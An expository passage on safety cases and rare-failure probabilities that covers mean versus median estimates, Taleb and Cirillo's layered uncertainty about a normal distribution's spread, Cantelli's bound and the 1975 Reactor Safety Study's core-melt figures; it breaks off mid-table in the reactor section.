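# How uncertainty about a small failure probability should change the estimate in a safety case

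## Safety cases, rare failures and uncertainty about a probability

A safety case is a document that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose. A company that wants to run a reactor or a railway signalling system writes one, and a regulator reads it before deciding whether to approve the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers and health services have since adopted it, and the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

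ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for UK Ministry of Defence projects, repeats the ministry's standard definition, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A good safety case for a valve in a power station therefore doesn't show that the same valve is safe on a submarine. In established practice, the case also grows with the system, from early design to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues complain that work on AI has mostly reduced it to a judgement at release. The last case below concerns how to decide how much confidence such a judgement deserves.

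The ministry's definition contains no number, but people who have to decide whether a system is safe enough tend to use one. It is usually a failure probability, the chance that the system fails on one demand, in one year or over one deployment. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, as when a reactor overheats and needs shutting down. The unit has to be stated because some systems face demands far more often than others. One failure per thousand demands may be acceptable for a shutdown system that has to act once in ten years, but at that rate a driver who brakes a hundred times a day would lose the brakes about every ten days. A failure rate also gives only an average and doesn't predict when failures will happen. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the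 example of a plant that loses its outside power supply at a rate of 0.05 per year. The losses would be twenty years apart on average, but two could still happen in the same winter.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) mentions a controversial requirement of one failure in a billion hours for some flight-critical aircraft electronics, and railway signalling systems that apparently need one in a trillion. At one failure in a billion hours, a thousand aircraft flying day and night would be expected to produce one failure in about 114 years, so nobody can establish such a rate by waiting and counting failures. It has to be inferred from reasoning about the design, tests of parts and experience with similar systems, and each of these can be wrong.

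### Chance in the world and ignorance of its size

Engineers distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which Bishop and colleagues call "uncertainty-in-the-world", from epistemic uncertainty, which they call uncertainty in "beliefs-about-the-world". Training slides from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, illustrate the difference with a relief valve. The number of times the valve will open before it sticks is random, even to someone who knows everything about valves of that type. Its failure rate has a fixed true value, which the engineers don't know. More data can reduce their uncertainty about the rate but not the randomness in when the valve sticks.

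In practice the two kinds of uncertainty are mixed. An engineer who designs for wind loads treats the wind as random, but estimates its statistics from limited weather records. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, use this example to argue that a model of chance also includes uncertainty from limited knowledge.

A program can be given a probability of failure per demand because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will make it fail or when those inputs will occur in use. This view prevailed, but Bishop and colleagues recall that some software experts once thought failure probabilities were meaningless for programs, since a program that fails on some input will fail on that input every time.

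Much of the vocabulary for separating a failure probability from uncertainty about it comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They reserve "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including imagined ones, and "probability" for a degree of belief. They scale these degrees with a basket of a thousand numbered coupons. A belief of 0.632 is the confidence a person has in drawing number 632 or lower. In their sense, an unknown failure probability is a frequency, and an assessor has a spread of belief over its possible values.

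### One demand

Suppose an assessor lists the possible failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and gives each a weight w₁, w₂ and so on for how credible it is, with the weights adding up to 1. The chance that the system fails on the next demand is then

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

which is the average of the possible values, weighted by credibility: the mean failure probability. Kaplan and Garrick obtain the chance of heads on the next toss of a doubtful coin in this way, from a curve of belief over how often the coin lands heads. Bishop and colleagues give the same formula for software, and add that the mean is the number an expert might plug into the safety case of the larger plant, since it takes account of both the chance and the ignorance.

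Suppose an assessor is comparing two designs of emergency valve. The old design has such a long record that its failure probability is known to be 0.001 per demand. The assessor is 90% sure that the new design never fails, and gives a 10% chance to a flaw that makes it fail with probability 0.01 per demand. The new valve's mean failure probability is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. For the assessor, the two valves are therefore equally likely to fail on the next demand, and someone betting on that one demand should accept the same odds on either.

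So being very unsure about a failure probability of 0.001 is not, on its own, a reason to use a larger number for one demand, provided that 0.001 was already the mean. Often it wasn't, for reasons given below.

### Many demands with one unknown probability

Over a thousand demands, the old valve has a 63% chance of failing at least once, and the new valve has about a 10% chance. The old valve works every time with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.37. The new valve has a 90% chance of being free of the flaw, in which case it never fails. If it has the flaw, it is almost certain to fail at some point, because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is less than one in ten thousand.

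| | Old valve: 0.001 for certain | New valve: 90% zero, 10% 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the next demand | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected failures in 1,000 demands | 1 | 1 |
| At least one failure in 1,000 demands | 63% | 10% |
| Average number of failures, if there are any | 1.6 | 10 |
| Five or more failures in 1,000 demands | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| Failure on both of two demands | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

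The new valve's failures cluster because each demand is evidence about a flaw that would affect every demand. One failure proves that the flaw is there and raises the chance of failure on the next demand from 0.001 to 0.01. A hundred demands without a failure cut the probability of the flaw from 10% to about 4%, and the mean failure probability from 0.001 to 0.0004. The old valve's failure probability is already known, so no run of successes or failures changes the estimate.

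Bishop and colleagues warn against calculating the chance of surviving m demands as (1 − mean)ᵐ, using the mean failure probability. The correct value is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over the possible values of the failure probability p. For more than one demand, (1 − p)ᵐ is a curve that bends upward, so spreading the possible values around an unchanged mean always raises the chance of getting through without a failure. Contrary to what many people expect, this uncertainty makes a first failure less likely over the system's life.

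Whether this makes the new valve safer depends on the consequences of failure. If the first failure would destroy the plant, the new valve's 10% chance of failing is plainly better than the old valve's 63%. If each failure adds its own separate damage, the expected damage is the same for both valves, though a very bad total is far more likely with the new one. If the plant relies on redundancy, uncertainty about the new valve increases the risk. Suppose two valves of the same design sit in line, the plant is in danger only if both fail, and their failures are independent once the design's failure probability is fixed. Two old valves fail together once in a million demands. Two new ones are ten times as likely to fail together, because any design flaw would affect both.

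This happens because every demand falls on the same valve, which either has the flaw or doesn't. If a thousand devices of unrelated makes each had a separate 10% chance of a flaw and each faced one demand, the chance of at least one failure would be back at 63%. Copies of the same software, by contrast, all contain the same design errors. It is therefore worth checking whether the doubt applies to each unit separately or to their common design before multiplying a failure probability up to a fleet or a lifetime.

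### Two meanings of "upper tail"

The phrase "upper tail" causes confusion in discussions of rare failures because people use it for two different things. It can mean the extreme outcomes of some quantity, such as the highest floods on a river or the accidents with the most deaths. It can also mean the high values that an uncertain failure probability might turn out to have. A dike engineer who worries about an eight-metre flood is thinking of the first meaning. The same engineer may also worry about the second, that the yearly probability of a flood over the top of the dike has been estimated at 0.001 but is really 0.01.

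Kaplan and Garrick draw a diagram that shows both the frequency of damage and the uncertainty about that frequency. The horizontal axis measures damage, and the height of a curve gives the frequency of damage at least that great. Since nobody knows the true curve, they draw a family of curves, each with a level of confidence. On the 90% curve, the assessor is 90% confident that the true frequency is no higher than the one shown. For the same damage, a curve with a higher confidence level gives a higher frequency.

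A fair lottery has extreme outcomes and exact odds, so its only upper tail is in the outcomes. The new valve either works or fails, and neither outcome is extreme, so the whole difficulty lies in the uncertain probability of failure. A long record of ordinary floods can bring the curves closer together near the heights it covers, but it doesn't reduce the severity of an eight-metre flood.

They introduced the family of curves because, when an analyst presents a single one, somebody always asks how confident the analyst is in it. Taken literally, they observe, this means "How confident are you in your state of confidence?", which seems to have no answer. It gets one once frequency and belief are separate things. (Somebody can of course ask it again about the family of curves, and that is where the layered errors of the next section begin.)

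### Mean, median and 95th percentile

An assessor with a spread of possible failure probabilities usually reports one or two numbers from it. The true probability is equally likely to be above or below the median, and the assessor is 95% sure it is below the 95th percentile. The mean is the weighted average already described. For the new valve, the median is zero, the 95th percentile is 0.01 and the mean is 0.001, so a report that gave only the median would put the valve's failure probability at zero.

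Test results show a smaller version of the same gap. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a system that survives 4,602 test demands without a failure. This supports 99% confidence that its failure probability is below 0.001 per demand, because a system with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 would pass such a test only about 1% of the time. The conclusion also requires that the test demands resemble real ones and that the testers notice every failure. If every failure probability between 0 and 1 was equally credible before the test, then afterwards the 99th percentile is about 0.001, the mean about 0.0002 and the median about 0.00015. All three figures are correct summaries, but someone who reads the 0.001 as the chance of failure on the next demand overestimates it by a factor of nearly five.

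In that example the confusion errs on the safe side. Using the median badly understates the risk when errors are multiplicative, meaning that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be ten times the estimate or a tenth of it. The average of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, so the mean is about five times the estimate. The mean is higher because an overestimate can exceed the true value by no more than the estimate itself, while an underestimate can fall short by much more.

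Assessors of rare failures usually express such errors with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the uncertain value follows a bell curve. Siu and colleagues give an example for the frequency of damage to a reactor's core. The 5th percentile is one in a million per reactor-year and the 95th is one in ten thousand. The median is one in a hundred thousand, and the 95th percentile is ten times that, a ratio nuclear assessors call the error factor. The mean is 2.7 times the median and sits at the 76th percentile. The mean of a lognormal is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, about 1.4 in this case. Because σ is squared, the mean rises quickly as the spread widens.

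In the reactor example, the highest 5% of the possible values contributes about 40% of the mean. The assessor has the least evidence about those values, so two careful people who agree on the median and roughly on the range can still differ a good deal over the mean.

Siu and colleagues concede that the mean has no everyday intuitive meaning, but defend it as a single number that is easy to compute and makes some allowance for uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick argue that reducing a family of curves to one number loses a great deal of information. The two valves suggest that each side is partly right. The mean is all that is needed for a single demand, but over a thousand demands one valve has a 63% chance of failure and the other 10%, even though their means are the same.

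Uncertainty about the inputs to a calculation can also change the mean failure probability, even if the best guess for each input stays the same. Li and colleagues consider a structure that fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and both are normally distributed. If those four figures are exact, the failure probability is 0.0027. If each figure is instead uncertain by about 20%, centred on the same value, the mean failure probability rises to 0.022, about eight times as high, with a 95% range from about 2 in 100 million to 0.16.

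Changing only the average strength shows why. Lowering it from 50 to 40 raises the failure probability to 0.032, while raising it to 60 reduces the probability to 0.0001. The average of those two probabilities is 0.016, about six times the original figure, because a drop of 10 in strength increases the failure probability far more than a rise of 10 reduces it.

Better information may not bring the estimated failure probability back down. Li and colleagues next suppose that five measurements of strength and five of load show, on average, lower strength and higher load than assumed. The relative spread in the failure probability shrinks by 63%, but the low end of its 95% range rises to 0.0037, which is higher than the 0.0027 originally calculated.

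In this example, the engineers estimated a failure probability from four inputs that they treated as exact, although they doubted them. Including that doubt makes the estimate for a single trial 0.022 before any measurements. Real safety cases are rarely this clear, but the same questions apply to each case below: what did somebody estimate, what did they or their critics doubt about it, and what number results once that doubt is included?

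## A normal distribution whose spread is uncertain

The normal distribution, or bell curve, gives extreme values very small probabilities. A normal quantity lands more than three standard deviations above its mean about once in 740 draws, and more than five above it about once in 3.5 million. The probability of landing more than ten above it is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. The standard deviation, written σ, measures how widely the values spread. A safety case that uses these probabilities needs a value for σ, which is nearly always an estimate.

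Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, argue that an estimate must have an error, since a figure without one would be a certainty. The size of the error is also an estimate, so it has an error too, and so on without end. They conclude that a forecaster who starts from a normal distribution and allows for all these errors ends up with fatter tails, meaning more probability on extreme values. Taleb (2012), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, had already worked out most of the mathematics. He concluded there, more harshly, that outside a few special situations people should give up the normal distribution, "along with any attempt to measure small probabilities".

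### One doubt about the spread

One of Taleb's examples has a σ of 1.5 and a threshold of 6, which could describe a dike in metres. The highest water level of the year varies normally around its usual value with a σ of 1.5 metres, and the top of the dike is 6 metres, or four standard deviations, above that value. The chance of a flood over the top is then about 1 in 32,000 per year.

Now suppose σ is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8 metres, 20% below or above the estimate. The yearly chance is 1 in 3.5 million at 1.2 metres and 1 in 2,300 at 1.8 metres. The mean failure probability is the average of the two, 1 in 4,700, which is nearly seven times the original figure. It rises because a larger σ adds far more to the probability than a smaller one can remove, as in Li and colleagues' structure.

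The same doubt about σ lowers the estimate if the dike is much lower. With the top only 1.5 metres (one standard deviation) above the usual level, the yearly chance of a flood falls from 15.9% to 15.4%.

To find where the effect changes sign, write Q(z) for the chance that a normal quantity lands more than z standard deviations above its mean. The chance of exceeding a threshold K, measured from the mean, is Q(K/σ). Averaging over two values of σ, one on either side of the estimate, raises this chance if its curve against σ bends upward there, and lowers it if the curve bends downward. The bend is the second derivative with respect to σ:

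(K/σ³) × φ(K/σ) × (K²/σ² − 2)

φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For thresholds above the mean, every factor except the last is positive, so the sign changes at K = √2·σ, or about 1.41 standard deviations. Uncertainty about σ raises the probability of exceeding a threshold beyond this point and lowers it for a nearer threshold. The result is exact for small errors, and an error of 20% hardly moves this point.

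Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts the start of the tail further out, at 2.13 standard deviations, because he defines it by where the bell curve rises. Uncertainty about σ raises the curve within 0.66σ of the mean and beyond 2.13σ, and lowers it in between. For a dike engineer, 1.41 is the more useful number, because the chance of water going over the top matters more than the height of the curve at exactly that level.

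The factor of √2 assumes that the average of the possible σ values stays at the estimate. If the average variance (σ²) stays at its estimate instead, the factor becomes √3. If the average precision (1/σ²) does, doubt about σ raises the chance at every threshold above the mean. Taleb and Cirillo keep the average σ at its estimate in one part of their paper and the average precision in another. For very rare events, doubt raises the chance under all three choices.

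In the blog post *Black Swans, Fat Tails, and me*, the stock market analyst Daniel (2012) draws a practical lesson from Taleb's work, that a little doubt about a normal model "will do all the same damage" as a very fat-tailed distribution. Analysts estimate σ mostly from ordinary values near the centre, then use it to estimate the 99th percentile, where they have little data. The comparison with a fat-tailed distribution is right about the far tail but overstated for the 99th percentile. If σ may be 10% too high or too low, the 1% chance of exceeding that percentile rises only to 1.1%.

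### Doubt about the doubt

Taleb and Cirillo then repeat the step. They multiply σ by (1+e) or (1−e), with equal chances, to allow for an error of relative size e. They multiply the result by (1+e) or (1−e) again, to allow for an error in that error, and continue for n layers. This gives 2ⁿ paths, but the order of the steps doesn't matter. Every path with j upward steps ends at the same value,

σ(1+e)ʲ(1−e)ⁿ⁻ʲ

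and there are C(n, j) such paths, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j steps out of n. The final distribution is therefore a mixture of n+1 normal distributions with the same mean, in which the one with j upward steps has weight C(n, j)/2ⁿ.

The variance of such a mixture is the average of the variances of its parts. A single layer multiplies the average of σ² by

½[(1+e)² + (1−e)²] = 1 + e²

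because the terms in 2e cancel. The steps are independent, so n layers give a variance of σ²(1+e²)ⁿ. The same calculation with fourth powers, which respond more strongly to extreme values, gives a factor of 1 + 6e² + e⁴ per layer. That is more than the square of 1 + e², so each layer changes the shape of the distribution as well as its width.

The table gives Taleb and Cirillo's published ratios, with σ set to 1. Each entry is the chance that the mixture exceeds K, divided by the chance that the original normal distribution does.

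| Layers | e = 0.01, K = 3 | e = 0.01, K = 5 | e = 0.01, K = 10 | e = 0.1, K = 3 | e = 0.1, K = 5 | e = 0.1, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.017 | 1.155 | 7 | 2.74 | 146 | 1.09 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 1.035 | 1.326 | 45 | 4.43 | 805 | 8.99 × 10¹⁵ |
| 15 | 1.052 | 1.514 | 221 | 5.98 | 1,980 | 2.21 × 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 1.069 | 1.720 | 922 | 7.38 | 3,529 | 1.20 × 10¹⁸ |
| 25 | 1.086 | 1.943 | 3,347 | 8.64 | 5,321 | 3.62 × 10¹⁸ |

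Taleb and Cirillo swapped the captions of their two tables in the 2019 paper, so the columns here have the opposite labels. They repeat the mistake in the text, where they give the ratio of 3.62 × 10¹⁸ for an error of "just 0.01". Taleb had the labels right in 2012, but the 2020 book has the same mistake.

The published ratio of 3.62 × 10¹⁸ is correct for e = 0.1 and impossible for e = 0.01. With e = 0.01, the path on which all 25 layers increase σ reaches only 1.01²⁵ = 1.28. A normal quantity with that σ exceeds 10 with a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is some 400 million times the original 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. All the other paths in the mixture have a smaller σ, so the mixture's ratio must be lower still. With e = 0.1, the 26 parts of the mixture add up to a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, and dividing that by 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ gives the published ratio. The five-layer entry is easy to check by hand,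 because the path with five upward steps, which has a σ of 1.61 and a weight of 1/32, accounts for practically the whole ratio of 1.09 × 10¹².

With an error of 10% in each of 25 layers, the chance of exceeding five standard deviations rises from 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 660. For ten standard deviations, it rises from practically zero to 1 in 36,000. The variance rises by only 28%, which makes the standard deviation 13% larger. A normal distribution with that larger standard deviation would exceed ten of the original standard deviations about 68,000 times as often as the original distribution. The rest of the increase comes from the change in shape. Paths on which σ ends up between three and six times its estimate have a combined weight of 0.7%, but they account for more than 90% of the final probability of exceeding ten standard deviations.

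Twenty-five layers of doubt amount to an ordinary statement about σ, that it has a 5% chance of being more than twice the estimate and an 11% chance of being less than half of it. An engineer who started with about the same spread of belief would have got about the same tail without any regress. Any finite number of layers reduces to a single distribution for σ in this way, because only the averaged weights matter for one outcome. With e = 0.01, the 25 layers are nearly equivalent to a single error of 5%.

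This makes the argument less mysterious, and I think more useful, than the picture of an endless regress suggests.

The dispute over the ten-standard-deviation probability is about whether σ could be wrong by a factor of two or more, and people can look for evidence on that.

### Constant errors and shrinking errors

If the error stays the same size in every layer, the variance σ²(1+e²)ⁿ grows without limit as n increases. This holds for any e above zero, even 0.00001%, as Taleb and Cirillo stress, but the growth can be extremely slow. With an error of 10%, the variance takes 70 layers to double, and with an error of 0.00001%, it takes about 69 trillion.

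As layers of uncertainty are added, the variance keeps growing, but the tail probabilities eventually fall. One upward and one downward step multiply σ by (1+e)(1−e) = 1 − e², which is less than 1, so σ drifts down along a typical path. The average σ stays at the estimate only because a shrinking share of paths reaches larger and larger values. With e = 0.1, the chance of exceeding ten original standard deviations peaks at roughly 0.6% after four or five hundred layers and then declines towards zero. Someone who carried this regress to infinity would end up almost certain that the outcome equals the mean. It is strange for added uncertainty to lead to near-certainty, which is a good reason not to read much into the infinite limit.

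Taleb and Cirillo also consider errors that shrink. If the first error is 0.2 and each later one is a tenth smaller than the one before, the variance is

σ² × (1 + 0.2²) × (1 + 0.18²) × (1 + 0.162²) × …

which settles at 1.23σ². (Taleb had given 1.28σ² in 2012, but the product comes to 1.23.) The average fourth power settles at 9.88σ⁴, against 3σ⁴ for a normal distribution. They call the effect on the variance "relatively benign", while warning that the tail risk still matters. For rare events it matters a great deal: the chance of exceeding ten standard deviations rises from 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ to somewhere near 1 in 100,000. Shrinking errors do put a limit on σ, since even the path with only upward steps ends at 6.7 times the estimate.

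In both versions every layer multiplies σ itself by a new factor. The argument in words seems to call for something else, namely an error in e. Taleb starts out that way in 2012, writing the second layer as σ(1 ± e(1 ± e)), before switching to the product in the general formula. Suppose the doubts stay nested:

σ(1 ± e(1 ± e(1 ± …)))

With e = 0.1 and endless layers, σ can then never exceed its estimate by more than 11%, and the variance rises by about 1%. The chance of exceeding ten standard deviations is at most 15,000 times its original value, which is still negligible. Taleb treats this case briefly and calls the result "very mild". An endless regress can therefore be explosive or nearly harmless, depending on what each new doubt is about. Knowing only that every estimate has an error isn't enough to tell which it will be.

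Taleb suggests that anything involving a forecast belongs with the constant errors, and that errors shrink quickly only in rare cases such as conventional sampling from a uniform population. He accepts stopping the regress if the forecaster declares the stopping point as an assumption not derived from the data. It is reasonable to require the same of a safety case, whether or not one accepts the infinite limit.

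Particle physicists stop after one extra layer of uncertainty. *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (2018) sets out a method for systematic errors, which come from flaws in an instrument or a theory and don't average out with more data. The analyst asks the people who estimated each systematic error how well they know it, then assigns it a relative "error on the error". This replaces the normal distribution with a Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution with longer tails, which lengthen as the error on the error grows. *Effect of Systematic Uncertainty Estimation on the Muon g-2 Anomaly* (2021) applies the method to a disagreement between the measured and predicted magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. *Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations* (2024) uses it to combine measurements of the top quark's mass.

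*Not Normal* (2016) examines the uncertainties that scientists attach to their measurements and finds heavy tails. Its model of how these tails arise requires errors of widely varying sizes. It also gives a reason for that range to be limited in practice: researchers are more likely to notice a larger unknown systematic error and either correct it or include it in the stated uncertainty. The paper therefore supports the idea that doubt about σ fattens tails, but not the idea that fresh doubts of the same size keep arriving forever.

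### From a lognormal to a power law

Taleb and Cirillo make a stronger claim in the second half of their paper, where they arrive at a power-law tail. In a power law, doubling a far-off threshold always divides the chance of exceeding it by about the same number, for instance 16. The tail of a normal distribution falls much faster, by a factor that grows with each doubling.

They work with the precision, 1/σ², and multiply it by many independent random factors. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal, so the precision is approximately lognormal. A normal distribution with lognormal precision has no simple formula, so they replace the lognormal with a gamma distribution, another lopsided distribution over positive numbers, with the same mean and standard deviation. A normal distribution with gamma precision is exactly a Student's t,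 which has a power-law tail. They defend the replacement as cautious because the lognormal has the heavier right tail, so in their view the gamma is a "lower bound" and the true result should be more extreme.

Taleb and Cirillo compare the wrong tails. The right tail of the precision contains high precisions, which mean a small σ and outcomes close to the mean. Large outcomes come from precisions near zero, where the gamma has far more mass than the lognormal. The gamma's density near zero behaves like a power of the precision, while the lognormal's vanishes faster than any power. They remark that the gamma gives "a little more mass to the smaller values", but don't work out what this implies for the outcomes.

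Their own illustration compares a gamma and a lognormal distribution for the precision, each with a standard deviation 0.7 times its mean. The two curves look almost alike, but they give very different probabilities for large σ. If σ = 1 corresponds to the mean precision, the chance that σ is above 10 is about 1 in 5,900 under the gamma and about 1 in 660 billion under the lognormal. The chance of an outcome above 10 is about 1 in 4,000 under the gamma and 1 in 560,000 under the lognormal. At that threshold, the supposed lower bound is about 140 times too high if the precision is lognormal, and the gap widens further out.

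If the precision is lognormal, the average of every power of the outcome is finite. An outcome is a standard normal quantity multiplied by σ, so the average of the pth power of its absolute value is the same average for the standard normal times the average of σᵖ. When the precision is lognormal, so is σ, and if the median precision is 1, the average of σᵖ is exp(p²S²/8), where S is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the precision. Under a power law, these averages are infinite once p is large enough, so the tail here is lighter than that of any power law, though still heavier than a normal one.

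Taleb agrees in an earlier chapter of the 2020 book that a normal distribution with lognormal variance is not a power law. General results support this. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) lists the Student's t as the mixture that results when the variance follows an inverse gamma distribution (equivalently, when the precision follows a gamma distribution). *The Curious Problem of the Normal Inverse Mean* (2024) cites a 1982 result by Barndorff-Nielsen and others that a mixture of normals has a power-law type of tail if the distribution of the variance has one. The power law has to be in the assumptions about σ already, and accumulating moderate errors doesn't create it.

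### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman explicitly assumes a power law for σ in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He treats the spread of future growth in consumption as unknown, gives its possible values a prior weight proportional to σ⁻ᵏ, and updates on n observations. If growth is normal for a given σ, the forecast is a Student's t with n + k degrees of freedom, so its tail is a power law however much data has come in. The value of one more unit of consumption grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls, which outpaces the shrinking probabilities, so the expected value of an extra unit in the future is infinite. Because of this exponential growth, the expectation would still be infinite if the prior for σ were lognormal. In practice, Weitzman argues, a cost-benefit analysis then depends on whatever cap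 the analyst puts on the worst possible loss. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that this "dismal theorem" needs an uncertain quantity without an upper limit, and a value of consumption that rises without limit as consumption nears zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it was to hit. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, also rejects the unlimited value, and adds that once there is a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending on cutting emissions than a fat-tailed one. These replies remove the infinity, but as Weitzman had foreseen, the result may still be enormous, and it depends on a cap that the analyst has to defend and nobody knows how to set.

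### A ceiling when the variance is known

An assessor who trusts the variance but not the shape of the distribution can still put a ceiling on the chance of an extreme outcome. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of landing k or more standard deviations above the mean is at most

1/(1 + k²)

For ten standard deviations this is 1/101, or about 1%.

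To prove the bound, let Y be the outcome minus its mean, divided by the standard deviation, so that Y has mean 0 and variance 1. For any positive number u, the quantity (Y + u)²/(k + u)² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever Y is at least k. The probability that Y is at least k is therefore no greater than the average of that quantity, which is (1 + u²)/(k + u)². Setting u = 1/k minimizes this average, giving the bound 1/(1 + k²). No better general bound exists, because a distribution with probability 1/(1 + k²) at k and the rest at −1/k reaches it exactly.

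That distribution looks nothing like a bell curve. If the assessor assumes a mixture of normals with a common mean, the upper bound at ten standard deviations drops to about 0.17%, or 1 in 600. The worst case is then a σ that is zero about 98.6% of the time and about 8.4 times the overall standard deviation the other 1.4%.

Cantelli's inequality also works when σ is uncertain, if the mean is certain and the assessor can state the average of σ² over its possible values. The number of layers of doubt affects the bound only through that average. After 25 layers of 10% errors, the average is 1.28 times the original variance, and the upper bound on the tail probability at ten original standard deviations is 1.3%.

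The upper bound from Cantelli's inequality is usually too high to be much use in a safety case. The top of the dike was four standard deviations above the usual level, where the bound allows a yearly chance of 1 in 17, compared with 1 in 32,000 under the normal distribution. Anyone claiming a probability near the lower figure has to justify the shape of the tail, because a correct variance isn't enough. The variance must also cover everything that can happen, which is doubtful for failures that don't lie on a smooth tail, such as the hidden triggers discussed later.

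### An estimate of zero

Taleb and Cirillo introduce their argument with an example. Someone says the probability of an event is exactly zero and, when asked how they know, answers that they estimated it. Taleb and Cirillo say that if the estimate has a symmetric error of 1%, the probability must be higher than 1%.

A possible error of 1% in an estimate of zero doesn't imply that the failure probability is at least 1%. If the error is one percentage point, the true probability is at most 1% and could be as low as 0, because it can't be negative. If 0 and 1% are equally credible, the mean failure probability is 0.5%, and it could be much lower if most of the weight is near zero. If the error is instead 1% of the estimate, the error is zero and the estimate doesn't change.

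Taleb is more careful in his earlier version, where he claims only that the probability must be above zero. That is correct whenever the assessor gives some weight to a positive value. But a regulator needs to know which positive number to use, and this claim allows even 10⁻³⁰.

The remark also blurs the difference between doubt about σ and doubt about a probability. Doubt about σ raises the chance of a rare outcome because that chance is a curved function of σ. The chance of failure on the next demand is simply the failure probability, so if the estimate was already the mean of the possible values, doubt does not change it, as with the two valves. The effect of adding layer after layer of doubt to a probability itself, as David Hume did in the eighteenth century, is a separate question that comes up with the estimates for nuclear reactors.

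## Nuclear reactor accidents: a small probability with a stated margin of error

In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a severe reactor accident in the United States could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors at the time, asked experts how likely this was, and they estimated around one in a million per reactor-year. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

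Eighteen years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), led by the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, gave an estimate with a margin of error. Its median estimate of the probability that a reactor's core melts was 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or 1 in 20,000. Rasmussen's team thought its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction, which gives a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 for a core melt. Most melts would do little harm outside the plant, but the team estimated that about 1 in 170 would kill more than ten people within a year.

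### How the team reached 1 in 20,000

No large commercial reactor had melted down by 1975, so Rasmussen's team built the estimate from smaller failures. They used event trees, which start with an event that could lead to a meltdown, such as a broken pipe, and follow it forward through the success or failure of each safety system. For each safety system they also used a fault tree, which works backward from the system's failure to the pump faults, valve faults and operator errors that could cause it.

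One of the study's accident chains starts with a loss of grid power, which happens about 0.2 times per reactor-year. The backup system that feeds cooling water then fails with a probability of 1.5×10⁻⁴, and the probability that nobody restores power within about an hour is 0.2. Multiplying the three gives 6×10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. The backup system's failure probability would be only 4×10⁻⁵ if the grid were still working. It is higher without the grid because some of the system's pumps run on electricity, and at the plant the team studied, two reactors shared one of the emergency diesel generators.

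Each number in such a chain has its own error. For core melts that start with a pipe break half an inch to two inches wide, the team gave a median of 2×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, with an error of about a factor of 3. For breaks between two and six inches, the median was 6×10⁻⁶, with an error of about a factor of 10. In both cases, most of the uncertainty was about how often pipes break.

Earthquakes were harder to assess because the team had no data on how strongly the failures of different safety systems were linked. An earthquake that disables each of two systems with a probability of 0.001 would disable both with a probability of one in a million if they failed independently, and 0.001 if they always failed together. The team chose the value halfway between these two probabilities on a logarithmic scale, about 3×10⁻⁵, and gave it an error of a factor of 30.

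### From the median to the mean

Calculating the mean failure probability from a median m and an error factor F starts with writing the uncertain probability as m × e^(σZ), where Z follows the standard bell curve. The 95th percentile of Z is 1.645, so F = e^(1.645σ) and σ = ln F / 1.645.

The factor of e^(σ²/2) between median and mean, given earlier without a proof, comes from completing a square. Averaging over the bell curve means integrating e^(σz − z²/2), and

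σz − z²/2 = σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2

The last term is just the bell curve moved to the right by σ, and its area is still 1. What remains is e^(σ²/2), so

mean = m × e^((ln F)² / 5.41)

The table applies the formula to the team's figures, treating their error bands as error factors.

| Estimate | Median | Error factor | Mean ÷ median | Mean | Share of the mean from the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
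| Melt after a small pipe break, per reactor-year | 2×10⁻⁵ | 3 | 1.25 | 2.5×10⁻⁵ | 16% |
| Core melt from all causes, per reactor-year | 5×10⁻⁵ | 5 | 1.6 | 8×10⁻⁵ | 25% |
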